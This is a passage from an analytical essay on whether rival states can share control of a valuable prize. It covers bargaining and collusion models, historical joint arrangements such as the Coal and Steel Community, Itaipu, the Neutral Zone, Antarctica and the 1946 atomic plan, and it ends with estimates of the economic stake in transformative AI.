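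A temporary boom affects cooperation differently from lasting growth. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let firms' expectations of future demand change along with current demand. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to cooperate in a recession, because a price war then costs them little in lost profits. At the same level of demand, they can sustain a higher price when demand is rising than when it is falling. Staiger, in *Collusion Over the Business Cycle*, lets fast and slow growth alternate at random and finds that if fast growth tends to be followed by more fast growth, the highest prices firms can sustain are at least as high in booms as in recessions.

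These models imply that a growing prize should help co-rulers keep sharing if they can punish each other, and that sharing is at risk when they expect the prize to stop growing or start shrinking. Moresnet can be read this way, since Prussia became less accommodating after the zinc ran out, although no zinc remained for it to seize.

The evidence from markets is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner support their theory with price wars among American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, both at times of high demand. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of American manufacturing, found little sign of price wars among concentrated industries in either booms or recessions. However, prices in industries with high profit margins tended to move against the business cycle, as Rotemberg and Saloner predict. Bernhardt and Rastad (2014) point out in *Country Cartels* that the two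 largest production wars in OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, came in 1986 and 1997, when demand was extremely low.

In *Collusion in Growing and Shrinking Markets*, Abbink and Brandts had pairs of subjects set prices in a market that either grew or shrank at a constant rate, with one sequence of demand the reverse of the other. Subjects cooperated more in the shrinking market, the opposite of what game theory implies. People who see opportunities disappearing may be more careful not to waste the ones that remain. Rivals who share rule over a growing prize might then cooperate less than the models predict.

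Growth can also attract outsiders. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (2014) starts from the usual view that growth helps firms cooperate, then considers markets that grow large enough for a new firm to enter. Vasconcelos, in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, finds that a potential entrant can completely undermine cooperation before it arrives, even if all the firms could cooperate afterwards. A price war delays entry by making the market less attractive, so cheating and its punishment hurt the existing firms less. Co-rulers could face a similar problem if a valuable prize attracted a third power. They might quarrel over how to keep that power out, or one of them might prefer a damaged prize that nobody else wanted.

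### A longer future and harder bargaining

Even when the threat of punishment would make a sharing agreement hold, the co-rulers must first agree on its terms. Fearon's 1998 article shows that caring more about the future helps with enforcement but can delay agreement. In his model, growth has much the same effect if the benefits of a deal and the losses from going without one grow together.

His model has two stages. Two states first hold out for one of two possible deals, each preferring a different one, and bear the costs of non-cooperation until one of them gives in. They then decide in every period whether to keep the agreement. If the better deal is worth x to the first state and the worse one y, the second state gets 1−x or 1−y. With r as the rate at which both discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ as their costs of going without a deal, the average delay when they do not agree at once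 is

(x−y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x−y)]).

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5, and the states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The average delay is one year, and the states agree within that year about 63 per cent of the time. If they discounted the future by only 2 per cent, the average delay would be five years, because the advantage of the better deal would be worth more over the long run, while giving in a year later would leave a state almost as well off as giving in now. If the discount rate is 10 per cent and everything at stake grows by 8 per cent a year, the states behave roughly as they would with no growth and a discount rate of 2 per cent.

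Fearon applies this to the arms race of the 1950s. In a memorandum of June 1955, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as a reason for holding out for better terms, although he accepts that verifying disarmament was also difficult. He also mentions the dispute between Russia and Japan over the Kuril islands, which has deprived both countries of trade and investment. Governments usually expect a territorial settlement to last a long time, so better terms are worth a long wait.

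The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals. Rivals can usually settle on something in between, and in models where they can make any offer and know each other's position, they typically agree at once. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when each side has private information. In some models with private information, delay still grows as the parties become more patient, because a tough negotiator proves its toughness by holding out. His argument is therefore better evidence that a growing prize can delay a sharing agreement than that it usually will.

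A longer future also makes it harder to share when the balance of power is about to change. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) reported a laboratory test of this, using a bargaining game from Fearon's 1995 article. Students were paired anonymously to divide a resource worth 1 dollar in each period. Player A proposed a division, and player B could accept or reject it. Rejection cost each of them 20 cents and led to a lottery whose winner took the whole resource in every remaining period. A's chance of winning was 30 per cent in the first period but 70 per cent from the second on, so B knew its position would soon weaken.

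After each period, a computer decided at random whether the game would continue, with a 30 per cent chance for one group of 36 students and a 70 per cent chance for another group of 36. In the 70 per cent group, B could expect about 2.1 dollars from rejecting at once. Accepting would bring only about 1.6 dollars, even if A offered the entire first-period resource, because A would offer much less once it was stronger. B should therefore have rejected any offer. In the 30 per cent group, B should have accepted any offer of at least 73 cents.

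Each student played once against every other student in the session, and then the whole sequence was repeated. The first time through, the two groups rejected first-period offers about equally often. The second time, results moved towards the prediction:

| First-period offers in the second round | Rejected, shorter future | Rejected, longer future |
|---|---|---|
| all offers | 51% | 63% |
| 50 cents or more | 45% | 61% |
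| 70 cents or more | 35% | 61% |

The difference between the two groups was only marginally significant for all offers (p = 0.08), but highly significant for offers of at least 70 cents (p < 0.01). These generous offers are the best test because they are the ones that, in theory, B should have treated differently in the two groups. The theory predicted how often people would fight less well. Under the theory, students with the shorter future should have reached a deal every time, but they rejected half of the offers, partly because the offers averaged only 63 cents.

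The prize in Tingley's experiment did not grow, and the conflict came from the coming shift in power, so the experiment is indirect evidence about growth. It still suggests that making the future more important need not calm rivals when one of them expects to be weaker by then. A growing prize would have the same effect on B if A's advantage grew at the same time.

### The argument from abundance

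Doubling a co-ruler's income usually less than doubles its value to them, although the analysis so far has assumed that the two rise in proportion. A second house is less useful than the first, and a government that has already paid for its hospitals will spend extra money on something less urgent. With diminishing returns, half of a vast prize may be almost as good as all of it, in which case neither co-ruler has much reason to gamble for the other half.

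A common way to represent this is to value a total holding by its natural logarithm. Suppose each co-ruler has a base holding of 1, which it keeps even if it loses a fight for the prize. A co-ruler that strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of taking the whole prize and otherwise gets none of it. Fighting costs nothing. For a prize of 1, striking first is worth more (0.7 × ln 2, or 0.49) than sharing equally (ln 1.5, or 0.41). For a prize of 100, sharing equally is worth more (ln 51, or 3.93) than striking first (0.7 × ln 101, or 3.23).

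| Size of the prize | Both share | Strike first | Partner strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 3.93 | 3.23 | 1.38 |
| 10,000 | 8.52 | 6.45 | 2.76 |

Sharing becomes the better choice once the prize is worth about five times what a loser would keep, and its advantage then grows with the prize. This contradicts the claim that joint rule needs low stakes. However, a growing prize does not make sharing more attractive if the co-rulers' other resources grow just as fast.

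Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on nanotechnology and AI, makes this argument about advanced technology, notably in his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. If total resources are about to grow enormously, he argues, each side can do so much better than it does today that fighting over its share makes little sense. Rivals would then have a strong common interest in reaching that future safely.

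Growth can therefore help even when a seizure is final. Suppose that the prize yields 1 this year, the base holding yields 1 every year, and δ is still 0.95. If the prize grows by 4 per cent a year, a year of sharing becomes better than the gamble only after about 41 years. That is too distant to outweigh the temptation in the early years, so seizing at once is better than sharing for ever. At 10 per cent, the wait is 17 years, and sharing for ever is better than seizing, even at the start. With constant returns, growth of 10 per cent would have made a seizure worthwhile at any fixed cost.

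Diminishing returns do not remove the fear of being attacked. In every row of the table, a co-ruler that expects its partner to strike does better to strike first. When the prize is large, a co-ruler is no longer tempted to cheat a partner it trusts, but it still needs a reason to trust that partner.

For diminishing returns to help, a seizure must also have some chance of failing. If the attacker's chance of success were 90 per cent, it would do better by sharing than by seizing only if the prize were worth more than about 1,000 times the base holding. At 99 per cent, the prize would have to be worth about 10³⁰ times the base holding. The risk matters only if a failed attacker loses its half of the prize, because a co-ruler that could fail and go on sharing would have nothing to lose by trying.

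How quickly returns diminish also matters. Bernhardt and Rastad model cartels of countries that care about the benefit their citizens get from oil or mineral income. They prove that if a country has no fixed costs and its benefit rises with a power of its income, such as the square root, its temptation to cheat rises as the market grows. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't make a country most tempted to cheat when its income is low and each extra dollar counts most. With fixed costs, the temptation can be high in both very bad and very good times and lowest in between.

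Whether a growing prize makes seizure more tempting also depends on how the value of a holding rises with its size. If the value of a large holding rises with its square root, half of the prize is worth about 71 per cent as much as all of it, whatever its size. A co-ruler with a better than 71 per cent chance of success would then gamble for a vast prize as readily as for a moderately large one. If value rises with the logarithm instead, the value of half gets closer to the value of the whole as the prize grows, so a co-ruler would need a better chance of success to gamble.

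Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in its work on compromise that some agents do not have diminishing returns. Someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible may value a second inhabited planet as much as the first. Such a person would value half of a prize of 100 at 50 and a 70 per cent chance of all of it at 70, and would prefer the gamble whatever the size of the prize. Other agents may value their position relative to a rival. A government that mainly wants to be ahead of its neighbour gains little if both become ten times richer.

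Two co-rulers can still reach a deal if one has constant returns and the other has diminishing returns. With a prize of 100 and the same odds, the first will share if it gets at least 70. The second, which values its total holding by its logarithm, will share for a little over 24, so they could agree on 73 and 27. With a prize of 10, the first would want 7 and the second about 4.4, so no division would satisfy both. A deal becomes possible once the prize is about 47 times the base holding. If both have constant returns, each wants 70 per cent, so they cannot agree however large the prize is.

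Unequal division is also risky if the prize confers power, because the co-ruler with the larger share may become strong enough to take the rest. Diminishing returns apply most clearly to things people consume, such as food, housing and comfort, and much less clearly to armies, whose usefulness depends on the size of the opposing army. If two co-rulers' forces both grew tenfold, they would be as evenly matched as before, and each co-ruler would have as much reason to worry if the other began to get ahead.

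## Have rivals kept joint control of anything that mattered to them?

Rivals have sometimes shared things worth far more than a river island. France and West Germany put their coal and steel under one authority, Brazil and Paraguay jointly own one of the world's largest power stations, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait split the output of two big oilfields. The bargaining models allow for this, but they also suggest that rivals would find it very hard to share a weapon. Attempts to put atomic energy under shared control failed in 1946.

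### Coal and steel

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which he said would make war between them materially impossible. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined them, and the six signed the treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951. The treaty took effect in July 1952 and ran its full fifty-year term.

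Coal and steel were worth roughly a twentieth of the combined national income of the European Coal and Steel Community's six members. The Community was funded by a levy of a little under 1 per cent on output, which raised about 50 million dollars a year in the mid-1950s. The output was therefore worth between 5 and 6 billion dollars, while the members' combined national income was somewhat over 100 billion. Sales overstate what the industries added to that income, because the price of steel includes the coal used to make it. Coal also supplied about three quarters of the six countries' energy, and no state could fight a long war without steel.

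France made the offer when it was about to lose its controls on German industry. The occupying powers had capped West German steel output at 11.1 million tonnes a year, and a separate international authority decided how much coal the Ruhr had to export. By 1950 the United States and Britain wanted West Germany to produce more. France faced a version of Fearon's commitment problem with a recovering neighbour. The community let German output grow under rules that also bound France, and it gave West Germany equal standing with its recent occupiers.

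A High Authority of nine people ran the community by majority vote and could not take instructions from governments. It could fine firms, break up cartels and forbid subsidies, but it needed the consent of a council of ministers for its most drastic measures. For most of these, a majority in the council had to include a state with at least a fifth of the community's output. In the early years only France and West Germany produced that much, so the other members could not outvote the two of them together.

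The Saar, a German-speaking coal and steel district, was an early test for the community. After the war, France had separated it from the rest of Germany and tied it to the French economy. In 1955 its voters rejected a plan for a European status, and in January 1957 it joined West Germany, taking about a fifth of the French customs area's steel output and nearly a quarter of its coal output. France accepted this in return for other benefits, including a deeper Moselle, which the steelworks of Lorraine wanted for their barges. The transfer caused no crisis, although France and Germany had fought three wars since 1870.

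The High Authority did less well when it asked governments for a sacrifice. By 1959, cheap oil and imported coal had left huge unsold stocks at the mines, and the High Authority asked the ministers for power to impose production quotas. France, West Germany and Italy refused, and governments dealt with the glut largely on their own. Governments accepted compulsory steel quotas from 1980 to 1988, when all of them had too many steelworks. By then coal supplied a much smaller part of their energy. When the treaty expired in 2002, general European law already covered both industries, so its expiry was not a breakdown of joint control.

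American protection probably did more than the community's rules to make joint control safe. By the mid-1950s the United States had about a quarter of a million troops in West Germany. France did not have to face a stronger Germany alone, and West Germany did not need a large independent army to defend itself against the Soviet Union. Before the treaty was signed, American officials had also pressed the Ruhr's industrialists to accept the break-up of their largest combines.

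The six countries also tried to share an army. In May 1952 they signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, in which German soldiers would have served under a common command. France had proposed the idea, but its National Assembly rejected the treaty in August 1954. West Germany joined NATO instead, and its new army came under an American supreme commander. The French deputies had several objections, including Britain's absence, so the vote does not prove that the power effect was decisive. Still, France accepted joint control of German steel without an outside power in charge but rejected it for German soldiers.

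The community also left little to seize. Companies kept their mines, mills and profits, and each government kept its own police and soldiers in the areas around them. A German government that wanted to rearm could have ignored the High Authority, which had inspectors and could impose fines but had no troops. The treaty would at most have given France some warning. The members jointly regulated property that they still held separately, which requires less of rivals than joint possession.

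### The Itaipu dam

Brazil and Paraguay built the Itaipu dam, which belongs to both countries. The United Nations' published text of their 1973 treaty describes the stretch of the Paraná river between them as "owned in condominium by the two countries". They had quarrelled in the 1960s over land near the Guaíra falls, where Brazil posted soldiers in 1965. In 1966 they agreed to split equally any electricity the river could produce. In 1982 the dam's reservoir covered the falls and most of the disputed land.

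Itaipu's *Annex C* (2022) reproduces the treaty's financial rules, under which Brazil and Paraguay divide the dam's installed capacity equally and their electricity utilities contract for it over twenty-year periods. Each country has the right to buy what the other does not use, according to the treaty summary by the FAO, the UN's food agency. Paraguay has never needed all of its half, so Brazil takes the rest.

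The Itaipú dam matters far more to Paraguay than to Brazil. It meets about 86 per cent of electricity demand in Paraguay and 9 per cent in Brazil, according to MercoPress' *Lula y Peña acuerdan acelerar la revisión del tratado de Itaipú* (2026). ABC Color's *Itaipú* (2026) puts the shares at 78 and 8 per cent. In 2024 Paraguay's government promised that a new tariff would bring the country 1.25 billion dollars a year. That is nearly 3 per cent of Paraguay's national income of roughly 45 billion dollars, but only about 0.06 per cent of Brazil's.

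Paraguay has an equal say with Brazil in running the Itaipu plant. Six directors from each country manage it and must always decide by consensus, Vilela explains in *Diretor brasileiro de Itaipu, Enio Verri garante tarifa reduzida em 2027*. Both parliaments must also approve any revision of the financial rules.

In 2019 Paraguay's domestic politics provided this protection. The two governments had quietly agreed in May on new terms for buying power from the Itaipu dam, which critics in Paraguay said could cost the country up to 300 million dollars. When the terms became public, the foreign minister and the head of the national utility lost their posts, and President Mario Abdo Benítez faced impeachment. Correio do Estado's *Brasil e Paraguai cancelam ata sobre compra de energia de Itaipu* (2019) reported that Brazil agreed on 1 August to cancel the accord at Paraguay's request. Brazil gave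 up a favourable deal, but that loss was small compared with the trouble a political collapse in Paraguay might have caused.

The present dispute over the Itaipu dam began when joint control became more valuable. For decades, much of the plant's revenue went to repay the debt from building it. The last payment came in 2023, when the financial rules were due for review after fifty years. Brazil and Paraguay could then cut the price of electricity or keep it high and spend the difference. Brazil, which buys most of the power, wanted a low price, while Paraguay, which sells part of its half, wanted a high one to pay for roads, schools and other public projects.

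Brazil and Paraguay agreed on a temporary compromise over Itaipu's tariff in May 2024. According to ABC Color's *Alliana viajará a Brasil para definir con Lula la tarifa de Itaipú* (2026), it raised the tariff from 16.71 to 19.28 dollars per kilowatt of capacity per month until the end of 2026, after which the tariff was to cover only the cost of running the plant. Brazil's director at Itaipu, Enio Verri, wants 10 to 12 dollars from 2027. If the utilities contracted for the same capacity, that would cut the plant's revenue by 38 to 48 per cent.

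Both governments have also used the higher tariff to spend money at home. According to Brasil 247's *Presidente do Paraguai rejeita redução da tarifa de Itaipu após 2026*, Itaipu's social and environmental spending is about 1.51 billion dollars a year, and Brazilian consumers pay some 80 per cent of the plant's costs. If each country gets half of the spending, Brazilians pay 1.60 reais for every real spent on their side. Alexandre Street, an engineer at a university in Rio de Janeiro, argues that this breaks the treaty and suits both governments. The equal partners have thus avoided some of the quarrel over dividing the income by charging electricity users for part of the spending.

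Paraguay suspended the talks in 2025 after Brazil's government acknowledged that its national intelligence agency, Abin, had spied on Paraguayan officials from June 2022 to March 2023, mostly under President Jair Bolsonaro. (MercoPress dates the suspension to April 2024, a year before the operation came to light.) InsideOver's *Quando il Brasile di Bolsonaro spiava il Paraguay* reports that the agents sought information about Paraguay's position on the tariff. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said that his own government had stopped the operation. Paraguay also summoned the Brazilian ambassador, and its foreign minister, Rubén Ramírez Lezcano, said that the partners would have to restore trust. The countries declared the matter closed in November 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Paraguay y Brasil impulsan relaciones tras tensión diplomática por espionaje*.

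Brazil, the stronger partner, had cheated by spying on the weaker one, which walked out of the talks in response. The dam kept running throughout. Spying may help co-owners avoid misjudging what the other will accept, but Brazil's operation set the negotiations back by months and does not seem to have won it a better tariff.

Paraguay and Brazil still had no lasting settlement on Itaipú in December 2026. The deadline for revising the financial rules had slipped from 2024 to 2025, then to 2026, and Ramírez Lezcano now expects to finish in 2027. President Santiago Peña, who had rejected any cut in the tariff, was removed by impeachment, and Pedro Alliana replaced him on 6 November. *Paraguay y Brasil acuerdan retomar este mes las negociaciones sobre Itaipú* (Ríos and Garay Caballero, 2026) reports that Alliana and Lula met on 4 December and agreed that their negotiators would resume work in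 Brasília on 16 December. The temporary tariff expires on 31 December. Fearon's argument about delay fits these talks well, since the last set of rules lasted fifty years and a slightly better price would be worth a long wait.

Paraguay's growing use of its own share may change the bargain, since it leaves less power for Brazil to buy under the old terms. In October 2026 the United States announced that an American company, Crusoe, and a Paraguayan partner would build an AI computing centre beside an Itaipu substation. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA anunciam acordo com Paraguai para usar energia de Itaipu* gives the centre's computing capacity as 106 megawatts at first, possibly rising to about 280. The larger figure would be 4 per cent of Paraguay's half of the dam, before counting cooling. The American statement did not mention Brazil. Veja's *Energia de Itaipu vai abastecer projeto americano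 de IA no Paraguai* quotes no objection from the plant, which said that each country is entitled to half the power and that domestic projects are outside its remit.

Brazil could presumably occupy the whole dam, but it would gain almost nothing. It already receives most of the electricity, so a seizure would mainly save it the money it pays Paraguay, while making Paraguay hostile and alarming the rest of South America. Brazil would win a war against Paraguay with or without the dam's electricity. Argentina, which lies downstream, worried most about the dam's military use. Some Argentines feared that Brazil could flood Buenos Aires by opening the gates, and in 1979 the three states agreed on limits to changes in the river's flow.

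### The Saudi–Kuwaiti Neutral Zone

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait agreed to share the Neutral Zone's oil before anyone knew it had any. In December 1922 Sir Percy Cox, a British official, settled the border between Kuwait and the lands of Ibn Saud, the future Saudi king. He left about 5,800 square kilometres of desert between them where both would have equal rights, largely so that nomads could keep using the pasture and wells. Companies found oil on land at Wafra in 1953 and offshore at Khafji in 1960.

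The Neutral Zone between Saudi Arabia and Kuwait suddenly became more valuable to its co-rulers after oil was found there, something that never happened with Andorra or Pheasant Island. The two states found the land hard to rule together, so they agreed in 1965 to divide it. By around 1970 each had annexed half and governed it alone, but they still share the oil equally, whichever part it comes from.

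At full capacity the fields can produce about 500,000 barrels a day. Kuwait was producing 2.6 million barrels a day before the Gulf crisis of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *East-West pipeline could become shared Gulf export infrastructure as Kuwait eyes joining* (2026). Kuwait's half of the fields' capacity is close to a tenth of that. Since oil provides around half of Kuwait's national income, the zone may account for 4 or 5 per cent of that income. The Saudi half is only about 2.5 per cent of Saudi output in a normal year.

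A permanent joint committee oversees the fields, and the companies that run them need permits and co-operation from both governments. Either state can therefore stop production. In 2009 Saudi Arabia extended the American company Chevron's concession at Wafra for thirty years, and Kuwait felt it had not been properly consulted. Kuwait also wanted the land at Zour, on its side of the line, where Chevron had its offices and housing. Khafji shut down in October 2014, and Saudi Arabia cited air pollution as the reason. Wafra shut down in May 2015 after Kuwait had withheld work permits from Chevron's staff.

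Hardly any oil flowed for about five years. At 50 dollars a barrel, the lost output would have been worth about 9 billion dollars a year, but both states lost much less. They had spare capacity elsewhere, OPEC limited their total production for part of that time, and the oil stayed in the ground for later. The stoppage cost each state little enough that it could wait for the other to give in.

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait ended their dispute over the oil fields they share with a memorandum on 24 December 2019, and production resumed in 2020. Kuwait News reported in early 2026 on the 119th meeting of their joint committee, which discussed matters such as a common way to handle taxes and a separate border lane for oil workers. Kuwait had taken over Chevron's former site at Zour on 20 January. The committee handles technical matters, and each government polices its own half of the zone.

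Neither state used force over the fields during the dispute. Saudi Arabia is much stronger, but it had little to gain from seizing them and needed Kuwait as a buffer against Iraq. In 1990 Iraq occupied Kuwait, and Iraqi troops wrecked the Wafra field. An American-led coalition drove them out the next year. Kuwait has thus relied on an outside protector, though mainly against Iraq rather than Saudi Arabia.

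Few other states have copied the arrangement. Rivals can share an oilfield, but most prefer a border when they can agree on one. Samuels notes that Russia, with Iran's support, called for joint rule of the oil-rich Caspian Sea until 1998, and also wanted shared sovereignty over part of the Barents Sea, which Norway resisted. Norway and Russia divided the disputed part of the Barents in 2010. In 2018 the five Caspian states agreed to leave much of the water open to all their ships but to divide the seabed, where the oil is.

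### Antarctica

Britain, Argentina and Chile claim overlapping parts of Antarctica, and Australia, France, New Zealand and Norway claim other parts. The disputes were small but occasionally dangerous. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of British scientists landing at Hope Bay, and a year later British marines tore down Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island.

In 1948 the United States suggested that it and the seven states with claims in Antarctica merge their claims and rule the land jointly as a condominium. Most of them refused, although the land was almost worthless. The Chilean lawyer Julio Escudero suggested freezing the claims instead, and this became the basis of the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states, including the Soviet Union, signed in December 1959. No state gave up a claim or recognised another's by signing. While the treaty lasts, nothing a state does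 there can strengthen or weaken its claim, and no state may make a new one.

The Antarctic Treaty also deals with the power effect. It forbids military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and any state with a vote may inspect any station at any time. There are now 29 such states, and they decide by consensus. The two superpowers gave up little by accepting these terms because neither needed the continent to threaten the other.

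The Antarctic Treaty survived a war between two of its members. Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands and South Georgia in 1982, but the islands lie north of the treaty's boundary at 60 degrees south, and neither side extended the fighting south of it. Delegates from both countries joined talks on Antarctic minerals in Wellington that June, the month the war ended.

No state earns a noticeable share of its income from Antarctica. Ice covers about 98 per cent of the land, and nobody knows how much oil or metal lies beneath it or whether anyone could extract it at a profit. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty adopted rules for mining in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify them. In 1991 the parties signed a protocol that bans mining altogether, which took effect in 1998.

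The ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, though people often say it expires in 2048. Until then, only the unanimous agreement of the voting states can change it. From January 2048, any of them can call a conference to review it. An amendment would need a majority there, including three quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991, and all 26 would then have to ratify it. The ban would also stay in place until binding mining rules replaced it. The main weakness is a clause that lets a state withdraw from the protocol if an amendment adopted by the conference does not take effect within three years.

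Antarctica is good evidence that rivals can set aside a dispute while the prize is worth little, and that they can make a lasting bargain because nobody knows who would gain from breaking it. A state that found a large, workable oilfield in its own claim would have a much clearer interest in breaking the treaty. No such discovery has yet tested whether the treaty would hold if the territory became more valuable.

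### Atomic energy in 1946

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed handing the technology to an international body. The bomb project had cost about 2 billion dollars, roughly 1 per cent of a year's national income. Atomic energy produced no revenue at the time and mattered almost entirely for war.

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that prepared the American position. Most of the ideas came from a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company in Tennessee. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential member. In a report that the government published in March, the panel argued that inspection alone would fail because the same mines and factories could serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at each government's intentions. The panel proposed an Atomic Development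 Authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. National governments could do only safer work, such as research with small reactors. Any government that mined uranium on its own would then be openly breaking the rules, and nobody would need to prove its purpose.

The panel expected that a government might one day seize the plants on its soil. It proposed spreading them around the world, so that the other powers would have plants of their own and perhaps a year's warning before the seizing state had bombs. In terms of the stake limit, this was meant to ensure that no seizure could be decisive. It is the most direct attempt in these cases to design joint rule around the fear of a sudden grab.

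President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought it was too weakly enforced. In his speech of 14 June 1946 he demanded certain punishment for violators, with no state able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. Acheson and Lilienthal thought this addition unwise. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and a voting rule would not make that decision easier. But the veto mattered a great deal to the Soviet Union, because it expected to lose most votes in a United Nations full of American allies.

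The two sides also disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Under the American plan, the authority would be set up in stages, starting with surveys of uranium, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once controls were working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing bombs within three months, with detailed controls to follow.

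| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | international control of uranium and plants | a ban, and destruction of existing bombs |
| Who is exposed in the meantime | the Soviet Union, open to foreign officials while the United States still has bombs | the United States, without bombs and unable to check on Soviet work |
| Punishing a violator | no veto | each state punishes its own citizens, and the veto stays |

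Under either order, one side had to weaken itself first and trust the other to follow. The United States could have destroyed its bombs but not its knowledge, and it would have kept the factories to make more. Chadefaux's remedy of giving up equipment would have done little here, because the United States, the only country that knew how to build it, could have quickly rebuilt it. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its own bomb project before it had the same ability. Plants in many countries would eventually have balanced each other, but the Authority had not built any, so this safeguard did not exist during the transition, when both sides needed it most.

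The UN commission approved the American approach at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and there is little sign that he would have given it up for any promise. American commitment to sharing was also weak. In August 1946, during the talks, Truman signed a law that barred officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Congress would not share this technology with its closest wartime ally, so rivalry with the Soviet Union cannot be the whole reason that sharing it failed.

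The failure did not lead to war. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and a war to keep its monopoly would have been enormously destructive. As in Oregon, the outcome was closer to partition, with each rival having its own bombs.

### Value and power compared

| Prize | Value to the co-rulers | Power effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel | about 5% of the members' combined income | high in 1940, much lower under American protection | shared rules for 50 years |
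| Itaipu | nearly 3% of Paraguay's income, about 0.06% of Brazil's | very low | joint ownership since 1973 |
| Neutral Zone oil | perhaps 4–5% of Kuwait's income, far less for Saudi Arabia | low | equal shares, with a five-year stoppage |
| Antarctica | close to nothing so far | low, and limited by treaty | claims frozen since the treaty took effect in 1961 |
| Atomic energy | small as income in 1946 | extreme | no agreement |

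Coal, electricity and oil are evidence against the claim that rivals cannot share anything valuable. Kuwait and Paraguay have each had a large part of their national wealth under joint control for fifty years or more. Atomic energy's low income did not make it any easier to share. The power effect therefore explains the five cases better than prize value does, much as the models predicted for the vineyard and the mountain pass.

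The low-stakes claim can be saved by applying it to the co-ruler that is able to take full control, since that side's stakes seem to be the ones that matter. Paraguay and Kuwait have the most to lose, but neither could take over what it shares. Brazil and Saudi Arabia could, but what they share is worth little to them. Andorra also fits, since France had the army and no reason to use it. Intelsat, the satellite consortium, was unequal in a different way, since the United States, its strongest member, at first held most of the votes and so already had control.

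The Coal and Steel Community is the most impressive of the successes because France and West Germany were more evenly matched, but it also depended most on an outsider. American troops made it unlikely that either country would use steel against the other, so control of coal and steel had less effect on the balance of power between them. Another explanation is that pooling coal and steel helped make the two countries friends, after which protection from each other mattered less. Both explanations are probably true, but the order of events favours the first, because American troops were in Germany before Schuman made his proposal.

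None of the successful arrangements put rivals in joint command of anything that could be used to coerce one of them. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait share oil revenue and police their own halves of the zone. Brazil and Paraguay share a power station and divide its output. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community followed common rules but kept their own mines, profits and soldiers. The Antarctic Treaty keeps soldiers and weapons out. In each case the co-rulers separated the income or use of what they shared from the power to seize it. The Acheson–Lilienthal report sought the same separation by proposing to spread nuclear plants around the world, but with uranium the useful and dangerous materials were largely the same.

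The United States could reassure France about West Germany because it was much stronger than either and did not want the Ruhr for itself. A similar guarantor might have helped in 1946, but the rivals then were the two strongest states in the world, and no third power could have protected one from the other.

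## How large is the stake in transformative AI and the long-term future?

In the autumn of 2026, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that mainly sell AI models, was running at about 130 billion dollars a year, roughly 0.4 per cent of American national income. AI was therefore still a much smaller source of income than coal and steel had been for France and West Germany in the 1950s. Most of AI's value to a co-ruler lies in what it may become, and estimates of that range from a slight rise in income to lasting control of the world.

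### Revenue and investment

Anthropic accounts for most of that revenue. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was 81 billion dollars at the end of October, according to Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company took in 17 billion dollars in the third quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's run rate was about 50 billion dollars at the end of November and had not risen for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The companies count revenue differently, so the total is approximate.

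Companies are investing far more than this. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect to spend more than 720 billion dollars on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, about three times what they spent two years earlier. Most of it is for AI. That is a little over 2 per cent of American national income, although some of the data centres are abroad. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) calculates from company accounts that these four and Oracle spent 31.8 billion dollars more in their latest quarter than their operations generated. In a November survey of fund managers, 52 per cent expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. The spending therefore reflects what companies hope AI will earn.

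Share prices have a similar limitation. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options, when it went public in November (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*). That valuation reflects the profits shareholders expect to keep, but not what customers gain beyond what they pay or what a government could do with the same technology in a war.

### How AI could speed up growth

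An economy can invest in more machines, but it can't quickly add more people. When the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argued that AI able to do any job would remove this limit. The economy could spend part of its output on more AI workers, and what they produced would pay for still more.

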